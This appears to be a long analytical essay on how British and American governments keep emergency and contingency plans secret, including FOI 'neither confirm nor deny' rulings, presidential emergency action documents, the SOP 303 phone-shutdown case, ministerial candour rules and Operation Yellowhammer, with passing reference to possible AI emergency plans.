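A department may regret confirming that it holds information. In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, a tax specialist, asked HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) about its use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in checking claims for research tax relief. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) recounts that HMRC confirmed it held relevant information but withheld it. After Elsbury complained to the ICO, HMRC argued that it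 should have refused to confirm or deny holding the information.

Official confirmation has a different effect from a leak. In *Rosenbaum*, former Special Branch officers had already talked about the party in a BBC documentary, but the Upper Tribunal still found that official confirmation would give people a different basis for drawing conclusions. The tribunal in *Williams* took the same view of a hotel that a judge had identified in open court. If a newspaper published what it claimed was DSIT's plan, the department could still refuse to comment, although the publicity would count in the public interest test.

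A journalist dissatisfied with the reply can ask the department for an internal review, then complain to the Commissioner and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, though each step is slow.

### How the Commissioner has ruled on contingency plans

In June 2019, a requester asked the Cabinet Office whether its National Resilience Capabilities Programme or the ministerial sub-committee overseeing it had developed "contingency plans for a climate emergency of any kind", such as extreme flooding. The requester also asked whether the sub-committee had discussed climate change and what records it had created about it. The Cabinet Office replied in November, after the Commissioner had ordered it to, and refused under section 24(2) to confirm or deny whether it held the information. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2021) upheld the refusal 21 months after the request.

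The Commissioner did not accept all of the Cabinet Office's reasons for refusing to say whether it held records. The Cabinet Office argued that an answer would show how often ministers discussed the subject, but the Commissioner replied that confirming the existence of records would show only that some existed. The Cabinet Office also argued that committee members needed to speak frankly. The Commissioner set aside the arguments against publishing minutes because answering "yes" or "no" did not require publishing anything.

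The successful argument was that if the Cabinet Office routinely confirmed or denied whether it had considered particular subjects, people could compile a list of those it treated as national security matters and those it did not. "Hostile actors" could then look for weaknesses in the subjects it did not. The Commissioner accepted this form of the mosaic argument as enough to satisfy both section 24(2) and the public interest test. She recognised a strong public interest in knowing whether the government had considered climate change as a security matter, but gave more weight to the risk.

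She reached the same result under the separate Environmental Information Regulations, even though they contain an explicit presumption in favour of disclosure. She also noted that the Cabinet Office had not claimed a blanket right to refuse and had accepted that other circumstances might change the balance.

The decision is the strongest British precedent for hiding whether a contingency plan exists, and the ICO still uses it as an example in its guidance. But it depends on the idea that confirming a plan exists reveals a choice about which risks to plan for. Now that the government has committed to planning for every risk in its classified assessment, the same request would be harder to refuse, at least where it concerns plans. The Cabinet Office could make a better case for refusing to say what a particular committee had discussed.

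The reasoning also applies poorly to floods, because no enemy can cause one. The Commissioner did not explain how a hostile actor would use an answer, and the "reasonably necessary" standard did not require the Cabinet Office to prove a specific threat. The argument is more plausible for an AI emergency, because someone who knew the government had no plan could choose to attack with an AI system.

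Royal Holloway, a university in London, cited a different ground, its commercial interests, when it refused to confirm or deny that it held plans for a no-deal Brexit. In that outcome, the United Kingdom would have left the European Union without a trade agreement. *Royal Holloway University of London (Education)*, a decision of July 2020, rejected this ground and required the university to say whether it held the information, and then either to disclose it or to issue a proper refusal. Most organisations expected to have to prepare for a no-deal Brexit, so it is difficult to see what a competitor would have gained from learning that Royal Holloway had done so.

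Two decisions from 2026 show how the Commissioner now treats refusals to say whether information about emergencies is held, although they concern drones rather than written plans. The ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2026), dated 9 February, allowed the government to refuse to say whether it held information about meetings of COBR, the national crisis committee, on drone incursions at Royal Air Force bases. An answer would have revealed whether ministers had treated the incursions as a matter for COBR.

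Three months later, the Commissioner ruled against the Cabinet Office in the ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2026), dated 19 May. The requester had asked how officials handled earlier information requests about the drone incident at Gatwick Airport, including whether they had referred any to the National Security Liaison Group. The Cabinet Office again relied on section 24(2). The Commissioner was not satisfied that refusing to confirm or deny was reasonably necessary for national security, and added that even if it had been, the public interest favoured an answer. The Cabinet Office had given no basis for refusing another part of the request, about referrals to a "clearing house".

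The February request was about what ministers had met to discuss in a crisis, whereas the May request was about paperwork. That difference probably explains the results better than the subject of drones does. Acknowledging only that a plan exists seems to fall between the two, because it reveals something about the government's preparations but not when ministers met or what worried them at the time.

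The ICO warns authorities against using these refusals "in a blanket fashion". It recommends that they identify the types of information where answering would cause harm, consistently refuse requests for them, and publish a policy explaining this. No such policy covers the government's contingency plans as a whole, and ministers have acknowledged several of those plans in Parliament.

### A request for AI records in the United States

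The Commissioner does not appear to have ruled on a request for an AI emergency plan. The closest case is American and concerns testing AI models before release, not responding to an emergency. On 7 August 2026, the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, asked for records of a voluntary framework under which AI companies would let the government review their most capable models. It then sued four government bodies under the American Freedom of Information Act.

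In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four categories, including the framework's text and the legal authority for it. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported from the letter that the reply covered 30 records totaling 60 pages. The office said it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and noted that it came despite the September agreement.

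However, the government disclosed which records it held in an index that described each one without revealing its text. One entry is a seven-page document entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal material. Another entry is a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from May.

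The index gives outsiders the framework's title, its length and the date on it, and they can dispute each exemption in court. British law does not require a department to attach such a list to a refusal notice, but DSIT could still give the title and date of an AI emergency plan while withholding every page. The American government could have tried a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that the framework existed, but it did not.

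## How does the United States handle secret emergency plans?

The US government keeps draft orders, called Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs), ready for the president to sign in an emergency. They include executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress. Each is written for a particular scenario and can take effect as soon as the president signs it. The public knows that PEADs exist, but nobody has ever leaked, declassified or used one, according to the Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022). The center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, campaigns for more oversight of PEADs.

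### Draft orders for the president

Officials wrote the first presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) under President Dwight Eisenhower (1953–1961) as part of plans to keep the government running after a Soviet nuclear attack. Congress might have been unable to meet, and the president would have had little time to consult lawyers or draft anything. Later administrations extended the idea to other emergencies that could stop the government from working normally.

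Outsiders know roughly what early presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) contained because other government papers describe them. Official reports from the 1960s indicate that various PEADs authorised the president to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine whether the detention is lawful. Others allowed the president to detain "dangerous persons", censor the news and stop people from travelling abroad. The Brennan Center also lists martial law, a general warrant to search people and property, and a halt to the Federal Register, the daily journal in which the government publishes its orders. These drafts date from past decades, and later lawyers may have softened or dropped some of them.

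The best evidence about more recent PEADs comes from a review that officials under President George W. Bush began in 2004. By 2008 they had increased the number of documents from 48 to 56, and it was still 56 in 2017. The Brennan Center used freedom-of-information requests to obtain more than 500 pages from Bush's presidential library about this review and further reviews in 2006 and 2008. The library withheld another 6,000 pages in full because they were classified.

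The released pages do not include the orders, but they mention some of the laws and court rulings that officials consulted. One existing PEAD relied on section 706 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed during the Second World War. The section lets the president take over or close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. An official called the wording "very broad", and the administration seems to have added three more PEADs on the same subject. The Brennan Center points out that a president might read the section's wording to include the internet.

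The evidence about detention is less direct. According to a June 2008 memo, Justice Department lawyers were still revising one document in light of a recent Supreme Court opinion. The Brennan Center concluded from the timing that the opinion was *Boumediene v. Bush*, in which the court had just ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention. If so, a draft order on habeas corpus had survived from the Cold War until at least 2008. This is a reasonable inference, but the lawyers may have narrowed the order, and nobody outside government knows how the revision ended.

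The released pages may also be unrepresentative of the full set. William Arkin, a specialist on PEADs, reviewed the pages for the Brennan Center and noticed that they mostly concern civilian agencies. He suggested that officials had discussed the military's role at a higher level of classification. Outsiders know how many PEADs there were and roughly what several of them covered, which is more than they would learn from a bare acknowledgement but less than they would learn from a public outline.

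### What Congress has seen

Congress appears to know little more about PEADs than the public does. American law requires the president to report even the most sensitive covert operations to at least some members of Congress, but it has no such rule for PEADs. The Brennan Center has found no evidence that any relevant committee has ever received them. In 2020 ten senators asked to see the Trump administration's PEADs, hoping to learn which emergency powers the president thought the Constitution gave him, according to *Trump's emergency powers worry senators, legal experts* (2020), a news story republished by Hot Air.

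Some members of Congress have since tried to make disclosure a legal requirement. The U.S. Senate's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024), a bill from Republican Senator Rand Paul, includes a section on disclosing PEADs to Congress, and a longer bill before Congress in 2025 has a similar section. In June 2025, Representative Stephen Cohen introduced another bill that would require the president to share them. Congress.wiki's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) shows no progress on it after the day he introduced it.

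PEADs attracted more attention in 2026, when former officials warned that President Donald Trump might use them to interfere with the midterm elections. One of these officials, former Department of Homeland Security chief of staff Miles Taylor, quotes Mark Harvey in Defiance News' *Trump thinks he has 'doomsday' powers to steal votes*. Harvey, a former National Security Council official who once kept the documents, called them "the Mad Libs for the most extreme measures of government". Mad Libs players fill in the blanks of a ready-made story, so he may have meant that the drafts leave space for names, places or dates.

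Two other former officials, Mark Medish and Joel McCleary, gave a similar warning. According to The Nation's *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy*, McCleary spoke of "a pretty firm belief" that PEADs provide for detention, which is weaker evidence than having read one. The journalist Seymour Hersh goes further in *The Secret 'Doomsday Book' That Enables Trump's Abuses of Power*, claiming that the administration has been using PEADs since Trump returned to office. Hersh also repeats the Brennan Center's statement that no PEAD has ever leaked or been declassified, so readers cannot check his claim against the text of one.

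The White House did not respond when a reporter asked about Taylor's concerns, according to The Daily Beast's *Ex-Trump Official Sounds Alarm on 'Doomsday' Plan White House Can Exploit*. Any government would find it hard to rebut such warnings while keeping the documents secret. It could say, for example, that PEADs do not allow soldiers at polling stations, but few critics would believe this unless someone independent had read the documents.

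### The Glomar response and official acknowledgement

The Glomar response is named after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When journalists learned of the project, the CIA tried to persuade news organisations not to report it. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, asked for the agency's records of those efforts, and the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

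In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington did not rule out refusing to confirm or deny that records exist, but it required the CIA to first explain its reasons publicly, in as much detail as it could without revealing the secret. The requester could then challenge the explanation, and the judge could look at secret evidence only after that. Later courts have required the agency to show that an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers the mere fact that records do or do not exist. British law imposes much the same requirement through its separate rules on confirming or denying.

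An agency cannot give a Glomar response about records it has already officially acknowledged. In *Wolf v. CIA* (2007), a researcher had asked for records about Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician whose murder in 1948 set off riots. The CIA refused to confirm or deny having any, although its director had read extracts from reports about Gaitán to a congressional committee in 1948. The appeals court held that the director had acknowledged those reports, but not any others the agency might have.

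*ACLU v. CIA* (2013) concerned a Glomar response, the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records about drone strikes. President Barack Obama and senior officials had discussed the strikes in public, and the court found it implausible that the CIA had no interest in them. The CIA had to drop the Glomar response but could still argue that exemptions covered the records themselves. An acknowledgement forces an agency to justify withholding its records, and it may well succeed.

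The acknowledgement has to be official. Leaks and former officials' books or articles do not count, so Taylor's description of PEADs would not help someone who requested them. A government archive's catalogue is better evidence. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (2018), part of the National Archives, lists a collection of draft "Presidential Emergency Action Directive" documents for various possible events. The Nation reports that officials with access to PEADs may not acknowledge that they exist, but the catalogue and the pages from the George W. Bush library would make it difficult for the government to deny knowledge of them in court.

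A Glomar response could still work for a narrower request. If someone asked for a PEAD on seizing data centres, the government could argue that it had acknowledged PEADs in general but never one on that subject. *Wolf* supports this argument because the court limited the acknowledgement to the particular reports that the CIA director had read out.

### Emergency plans and the exemptions

Once an agency admits it holds a plan, it needs an exemption to withhold the text. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information and would be the obvious choice for PEADs. But many emergency plans are not classified. For years agencies withheld some of these under Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Lower courts had stretched that exemption to cover internal documents that could help people break the law.

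The Supreme Court ended this use of the Freedom of Information Act's Exemption 2 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington state, had asked for maps and data showing how far the damage would spread if the munitions there exploded. The Navy feared that an attacker could use them. The court held that "personnel" in Exemption 2 refers to matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, which have nothing to do with explosives. The danger of releasing the maps could not bring them under that exemption, but the court left the Navy free to try other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one.

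After *Milner*, agencies with unclassified emergency plans relied more on Exemption 7, which covers records compiled for law enforcement purposes if releasing them would cause one of six listed kinds of harm. A plan for protecting a dam or a phone network is not obviously a law enforcement record, but Justice Samuel Alito had argued in a separate opinion in *Milner* that law enforcement includes preventing crime and maintaining security as well as investigating offences.

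An appeals court took a similar view in a case about dams on the Rio Grande, which the United States runs jointly with Mexico. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility asked the International Boundary and Water Commission for emergency action plans and maps of the areas that would flood if a dam failed. A judge ruled in 2012 that the commission could withhold the maps under Exemption 7(F), which protects life and physical safety, because terrorists could use them to plan an attack. In 2014, the appeals court agreed that emergency plans could count as law enforcement records, as Midpage's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2015) notes, and let the commission withhold both the plans and the maps.

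The people at risk in the dam case were easy to identify because they lived downstream. The next case concerned a plan for shutting down mobile phone networks, and nobody could say in advance who would be at risk.

### The plan for shutting down mobile networks

After the July 2005 bombings on London's transport system, American authorities cut mobile service in four tunnels to and from New York City without warning the phone companies or the public. According to *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by the president's telecommunications advisory committee (NSTAC), this caused disorder just when people most needed to communicate. The committee recommended a proper procedure, and in March 2006 the government approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303).

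The committee's account amounts to a public outline of the plan. State homeland security advisers or DHS officials would decide whether to cut service. A federal office called the National Coordinating Center would authenticate the decision and notify the phone companies. It would also ask the requester a series of questions to determine whether the shutdown was necessary. The shutdown could cover a single tunnel or an entire metropolitan area. A similar process would restore service.

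In August 2011, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), which runs trains around San Francisco, cut mobile service in four stations for three hours to disrupt a protest about a police shooting. In July 2012, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research group, asked DHS for the full text of SOP 303, including the questions. EPIC has repeatedly linked the plan to the BART shutdown, but government lawyers denied the connection. In *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2015), Verrilli, Mizer and colleagues wrote that BART had switched off the network on its own property without consulting the federal agencies.

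DHS first replied that it could not find any relevant records. EPIC had good reason to doubt this, since the advisory committee had already published the plan's title and approval date. EPIC appealed, and an administrative reviewer sent the request back for another search. DHS then found the plan and, in June 2013, released a copy with most of the text removed.

In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (Boasberg, 2013), James Boasberg, the judge who first heard the case, ordered DHS to release everything except names and contact details. He accepted that the plan was a law enforcement record but rejected both of the department's grounds for withholding it. The first, Exemption 7(E), protects techniques for "law enforcement investigations or prosecutions". Boasberg held that this wording did not cover crime prevention, which is the purpose of cutting off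 a phone network to stop a bomb from exploding. DHS replied late in the case that preventing an explosion also preserves evidence, but he did not think an ordinary English speaker would describe the plan as a way of gathering evidence.

The department also relied on Exemption 7(F), which applies if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of any individual". DHS argued that a bomber who had read the plan could defeat it, and that people near the bomb would then die. Boasberg did not dismiss the danger, but he held that an agency had to identify the people at risk with some precision, and here they could be anyone near any bomb in the country. In the dam cases, by contrast, the government could point to the people living in the flood zone.

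Boasberg suspended his order so that DHS could appeal, classify the plan or ask Congress for a new exemption. DHS appealed, and in February 2015 the appeals court reversed his decision. The Department of Justice's summary, *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), reports that the judges read "any individual" in its ordinary sense and found that it did not require an agency to identify victims beforehand. They also noted that nobody can usually know who will be walking past a bomb when it goes off. Boasberg had worried that the government's reading had no limit, but the judges answered that "the critical emergency itself provides a limit".

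DHS had also explained to the court how publication could cause harm. The plan depends on officials proving their identity, and someone who knew the verification methods could impersonate one of them. An impostor might then interfere with a shutdown or have the network switched back on too early. British tribunals have asked for a similar link between disclosure and danger in health and safety cases, and DHS would probably have satisfied them too, at least for the verification methods.

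EPIC argued that if the plan was so sensitive, the government should classify it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replied that it had to share the plan with state officials and national phone companies, and the appeals court accepted this as a practical obstacle to classification. The plan, *NCC Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) 303*, is marked "unclassified" and "for official use only". State and local officials may pass it to authorised security staff without asking DHS. A plan for an AI emergency might be hard to classify for the same reason if it relied on private companies to shut down their own computers.

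The appeals court sent the case back for Boasberg to decide whether DHS could safely release more of the text. In July 2015 the department released more passages, and Boasberg ruled that it could withhold the rest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016. EPIC lost on the main question, but Boasberg ordered the government to pay it about $20,000 in legal fees.

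Under Exemption 7(F), the courts had to decide only whether disclosure would endanger someone, not whether the secrecy was in the public interest. Britain's equivalent, section 38, also requires a public interest test. Under that test, EPIC could have argued that a shutdown is itself dangerous because it prevents people from calling an ambulance. EPIC raised the competing risks to public safety when it asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

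The questions for officials are the hardest part of the plan to classify as safe or dangerous to disclose. They presumably set the standard that a shutdown has to meet, which citizens have an interest in knowing, but an impostor who had read them could prepare convincing answers. DHS could perhaps have published the standard in general terms, such as a specific threat from a bomb triggered by phone, while withholding the exact questions. Civil liberties groups wanted DHS to disclose more. In comments to the federal communications regulator, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and two other groups argued that a secret shutdown procedure violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

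### Classified annexes

A government can also publish part of a plan and put the rest in a classified annex. President George W. Bush did this in May 2007 with National Security Presidential Directive 51 (NSPD-51), which sets out how the federal government would keep working in a catastrophic emergency. The published text defines such an emergency as any incident, anywhere, that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption affecting, for example, the country's population, economy or government. It lists the functions the government must keep performing and says who coordinates the planning. It also states that classified continuity annexes are part of the directive.

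Classified annexes like those to NSPD-51 are shallow secrets, meaning that the public knows they exist but not what they contain. A critic who has not seen the annexes can still object that the directive defines an emergency too broadly. The 2024 US memorandum on AI also has a classified annex.

Readers of NSPD-51 cannot tell how its secret annexes affect the published text. Officials have to follow the annexes just as they follow the rest of the directive. An annex might only list bunkers and telephone numbers, or it might give an official a power that the published text does not mention. Congress also uses classified annexes, for instance to set the budgets of the intelligence agencies, but its members can arrange to read those.

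### The secret-law objection

The executive has good reasons to hide some of what these plans contain. An enemy that knew where the president's successors would go after an attack could strike there too, and one that knew which networks the government would close first could prepare to use others. Secrecy also helps officials draft frankly, as they need to for any plan. An official who took part in the Bush-era review of PEADs called it an "urgent and compelling security effort, especially in light of ongoing threats".

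These reasons apply less well to the legal basis of the orders, which is the Brennan Center's main concern. It objects that PEADs amount to secret law because they may set out what the government can do to people without letting those people or their representatives read the rules. The Fulcrum published a version of this argument. Presidents increasingly claim that the Constitution gives them "inherent" powers that its text does not mention, and they often keep the legal opinions describing those powers secret. PEADs probably rely on such claims, so they may be the best record of how far a president thinks his authority extends.

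Congress can hardly restrict the president's emergency powers if it does not know which ones the president claims, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, and the Supreme Court has offered little guidance on whether inherent ones exist. But the court has made clear that Congress can restrict any of the president's constitutional powers as long as it acts within its own powers.

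Governments draft many documents they never use, and Congress does not expect to read them all. The executive could argue that a PEAD is also only a draft, since it binds nobody until the president signs it. But unlike most drafts, a PEAD is meant to take effect within minutes, in circumstances where judges and legislators may be unable to respond. Signing one might not make it public, because the president could also sign the old order halting the Federal Register, the journal in which people would normally read it.

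Goitein's distinction between rules and their implementation also narrows this dispute. Section 706 of the Communications Act is already public, but whether the executive believes that its wartime wording about "wire communication" covers the internet is secret. Knowing the answer would help a foreign enemy little, since it would probably expect any government at war to try to control its own networks. The answer would be more useful to Congress, which could amend the law before an emergency. Paul's bill addresses these communications powers and the disclosure of PEADs in separate sections.

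## What can a parliament demand to see?

A British minister may refuse to tell Parliament what a contingency plan contains, or even whether there is one, but may not falsely deny that one exists. If MPs want more than a minister offers, the House of Commons can order the government to produce papers. Governments usually obey such orders only in part and keep a good deal of control over which papers MPs see.

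### What a minister may and may not say

The UK Government's *Ministerial Code* (October 2025) tells ministers to be as open as possible with Parliament and the public. They may withhold information only when disclosure would not be in the public interest, which they should decide in accordance with the relevant statutes and the Freedom of Information Act. No regulator enforces this standard, because the Act does not cover parliamentary questions. Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House of Commons, said in November 2025 that the government's position on how the Act relates to parliamentary questions was unchanged, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2025). He had also reminded ministers to give full and helpful answers.

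The Code's paragraph on openness does not require a minister to say which public interest a refusal protects, so Abena Oppong-Asare could call the plans for catastrophic risks "internal and operational" and give no further reason.

The rule on truthfulness is stricter and has no public interest exception. Ministers must give Parliament accurate and truthful information, and those who knowingly mislead it "will be expected to offer their resignation". The Commons adopted the same terms in a resolution of 19 March 1997, so a prime minister could not free ministers from them by rewriting the Code.

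The 1997 resolution makes no exception allowing ministers to mislead Parliament, though ministers have sometimes wanted one. In 1994 William Waldegrave, then the minister responsible for open government, told a Commons committee that in exceptional cases a minister might have to say something untrue, and gave the devaluation of the pound as an example. Tomkins (2018), in *A right to mislead Parliament?*, calls it "astonishing" to claim that ministers may sometimes mislead Parliament, whether by lying outright or by keeping quiet.

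A minister who openly refuses to answer a question misleads nobody. A reply that is literally true can be worse. Suppose an MP asks whether there is a plan to ration petrol, and the energy minister replies that her department has none, knowing that the Cabinet Office wrote one last year. Her answer is accurate, but it will leave MPs believing that the government has no plan, as she intended.

The penalties for a false denial are political. The prime minister is the final judge of the Ministerial Code. MPs can also put down a motion accusing a minister of contempt of Parliament, which the Institute for Government calls the most concrete way to enforce the rules. It quotes *Erskine May*, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, which states that the Commons may treat a deliberately misleading statement as a contempt. A government with a majority can usually defeat such a motion, and MPs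 need some evidence that the plan exists before they can accuse a minister of falsely denying it.

Ministers have long claimed a wide freedom to refuse. In Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, the prime minister said that ministers could decline to answer questions within their responsibilities if they thought answering was not in the public interest. In Hansard (1984), another prime minister cited a "longstanding practice" of not answering questions on security or intelligence. In Hansard (1993), Robin Cook, an opposition MP, complained about refusals and read out *Erskine May*'s list at the time of subjects on which ministers would not answer. They included the security services, proceedings in Cabinet, and discussions between ministers and their advisers. The last two would cover much of the work of writing a contingency plan, even one for floods.

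A minister's refusal to answer can also stop other MPs from asking. In January 2026, clerks rejected an MP's written question about the unredacted plans for a proposed Chinese embassy in London because the government was refusing to answer on the subject. A deputy speaker then quoted the rule in *Erskine May* that bars written questions that repeat in substance one a minister has already answered or refused to answer in the same session. Westminster Brief's *Points of Order* (2026) reports that she added that the rule might not apply in this case. Under this rule, a minister who refuses to discuss "emergency planning" blocks many more questions than one who refuses to discuss the location of fuel depots.

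Ministers' recent answers on emergencies have varied a good deal. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the prime minister would discuss the security of ministers and the royal family, the security of military bases, and the robustness of the plans for keeping the government running in a disaster. Nick Thomas-Symonds, a Cabinet Office minister, answered all three parts in one sentence, saying that the government does not comment on security arrangements (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2026).

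Pat McFadden, then the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, had been more forthcoming in July 2025. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), he confirmed that departments meet to think through their responses to various crises, though probably not every imaginable one. He also agreed that a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was the "first port of call" for contingency plans on undersea cables. In a July 2026 answer in UK Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a minister withheld all details of how Britain secures its nuclear weapons but said that there is a comprehensive security regime with an independent regulator. It is hard to see why confirming that a continuity plan exists should be more sensitive than that.

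### Refusing to say whether anyone took legal advice

In July 2026 an MP asked how many times in the previous 12 months departments had consulted the Law Officers about the lawful use of emergency powers in planning for civil emergencies. The Law Officers are the Attorney General and the other ministers who are the government's most senior legal advisers. The answer of 15 July, in UK Parliament's *Law Officers* (2026), gave no number, citing a convention that governments do not disclose outside government the substance of the Law Officers' advice or the fact that they gave any.

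Most legal advice to government does not receive this second layer of protection. According to the Information Commissioner's guidance, quoted in *The Cabinet Office v The Information Commissioner & Anor*, a public authority can normally confirm that it sought advice without disclosing anything privileged. But the Ministerial Code forbids ministers to reveal without the Law Officers' consent that the Law Officers "have advised or have not advised". Ministers therefore can't even say that there was no such advice, so the convention works like a standing refusal to confirm or deny.

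In a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the Attorney General's Office (2020) gave reasons for not disclosing when the government has asked for legal advice. If people knew, they might draw adverse inferences, for instance that ministers doubted whether a policy was legal. Ministers might then avoid asking when they should, or ask unnecessarily just so they could say they had.

A legislature can scrutinise a plan more easily when the government withholds only the content of legal advice than when it also withholds whether the advice exists. If a minister said that the Attorney General had reviewed a plan for detaining people in a pandemic but kept the advice private, MPs could still ask whether the plan had changed as a result. If the minister would not confirm that a review had taken place, MPs could not tell whether any Law Officer had seen the plan.

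The fear of adverse inferences is reasonable when a question concerns one controversial plan, but less convincing for the July 2026 question, which asked for a single total across every department. Nobody could tell from a total of six, say, which plans had raised doubts. The Code also requires ministers to consult the Law Officers in good time before the government commits itself to critical decisions involving legal considerations, so outsiders would already expect a consultation before anyone used emergency powers. They do not know whether departments also consult during planning, which is what the MP was trying to find out.

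The convention has exceptions. In Hansard (2004) Lord Goldsmith, then Attorney General, said they were rare, and defended the disclosure of Law Officers' advice to the courts in the *Factortame* litigation. The legal blog Head of Legal reads a judgment by Mr Justice Blake as requiring people who use freedom-of-information law to get around the convention to show, in practice, that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in confidentiality.

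In 2018 the Commons used its political power to override the convention. Casalicchio's *EXPLAINED* recounts that MPs passed a motion demanding the government's full legal advice on the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but the government published only a summary. On 4 December the House voted 311 to 293 to find ministers in contempt, and they released the Attorney General's advice the next day. The MP who asked about emergency powers in 2026 did not have a majority behind the question.

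### Operation Yellowhammer

In 2019 the House of Commons obtained part of the government's planning for a no-deal Brexit through a humble address, a motion that asks the monarch to direct ministers to produce papers. Governments accept that such a motion binds them, but no court enforces it, and the House's main remedy if ministers refuse is to find them in contempt.

Operation Yellowhammer was a cross-government programme to prepare for the reasonable worst case of a no-deal Brexit. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office coordinated it. The public first learned the name in September 2018, when a press photographer in Westminster took a legible picture of an official paper. For most of the following year, Yellowhammer was a shallow secret, which MPs could ask about by name. In August 2019, the *Sunday Times* printed the contents of a leaked document.

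On 9 September MPs voted by 311 to 302 for a humble address proposed by Dominic Grieve, a former attorney general, as Civil Service World's *MPs vote to force publication of Operation Yellowhammer no-deal planning* reported. They gave ministers until 11 p.m. on 11 September to produce all Yellowhammer documents prepared since 23 July and submitted to the Cabinet or its committees. The motion, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Prorogation (Disclosure of Communications) Debate* (2019), also demanded nine named people's messages about the decision to prorogue (suspend) Parliament, including those on private email accounts and personal phones.

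Michael Gove, the minister in charge of no-deal planning, replied on the day of the deadline. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Humble Address Motion* (2019) contains two letters from him and a 20-point set of planning assumptions dated 2 August. Officials assumed, for example, that 50% to 85% of lorries crossing the Channel by the shortest routes might not be ready for French customs. Traffic could then fall to 40% to 60% of its normal level within a day, and lorries could wait up to two and a half days to cross. Three-quarters of the country's medicines came that way, and some had too short a shelf life to stockpile. Officials expected less choice of food, higher prices and possibly panic buying, but no overall food shortage.

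Gove removed only paragraph 15, on grounds of commercial sensitivity. The redaction achieved little because Rosamund Urwin, who had reported the leak for the *Sunday Times*, had the paragraph in her copy and posted it online. It described how two oil refineries might close, with the loss of about 2,000 jobs. The rest of the text was almost identical to the leaked version, according to The New World's *Government releases six-page summary of Operation Yellowhammer documentation*. City AM's *Yellowhammer* reported that the released version was dated one day later.

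Urwin's copy was headed "Base Scenario", while the government's version was headed "Reasonable Worst Case Planning Assumptions". The difference mattered because the two sides disagreed about what the document was. Gove complained that Keir Starmer, then the shadow Brexit secretary, had wrongly told the House that it described the most likely outcome. A reasonable worst case is deliberately pessimistic, but readers who had seen the other title had some reason to be suspicious.

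One of Gove's objections to the motion was that governments of all parties had kept the papers of the Cabinet and its committees confidential so that ministers could argue freely and officials could advise them frankly. He noted that sections 35 and 36 of the Freedom of Information Act protect the same interests. He still released the planning assumptions, saying that this did not compromise the principle because they were not a formal Cabinet paper. But MPs had asked for documents that officials had submitted to the Cabinet or its committees. By Gove's own account, he had given them something else, and he did not say how many documents matched their description.

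He refused the entire request for messages, calling it an "unprecedented, inappropriate, and disproportionate" use of the procedure because it named individuals who had no right of reply and seemed to require searches that would break data protection and human rights law. He argued that a resolution of the Commons could not set aside an Act of Parliament. This is a serious legal objection to searching officials' private phones, but it would not justify withholding an emergency plan held in the government's own files.

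Within two days, MPs had forced ministers to publish a document that the government had withheld. This took unusual conditions, because the government had no majority and some of its former supporters voted against it. The leak had also made the document's secrecy harder to defend. But prorogation began a few hours after the vote, so MPs were not sitting when the deadline passed and could not respond to what Gove had left out.

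The House also obtained less of a plan than the headlines suggested. The assumptions described what might go wrong, with only scattered remarks about how officials would respond. Gove said he intended to publish the government's mitigations later in a separate document.

Gove never claimed that publication would endanger national security. A minister would make that claim at once about a plan for war or terrorism, so the case is a poor guide to how much of such a plan MPs could obtain.

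### Reading a plan in confidence

In 2026 MPs dealt with the security objection in advance. On 4 February the Commons passed a humble address for papers about Lord Mandelson, including those on his vetting and appointment as ambassador to Washington. The motion made an exception for "papers prejudicial to UK national security or international relations", which ministers had to refer to the Intelligence and Security Committee instead. The wording appears in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), the record of a debate on 3 June.

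The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from both Houses, who are subject to part of the Official Secrets Act and routinely read highly classified material. It usually examines the intelligence agencies and the security work of a few departments. The Justice and Security Act 2013 sets out its powers, and normally allows the prime minister to make the ISC leave sensitive material out of its reports to Parliament.

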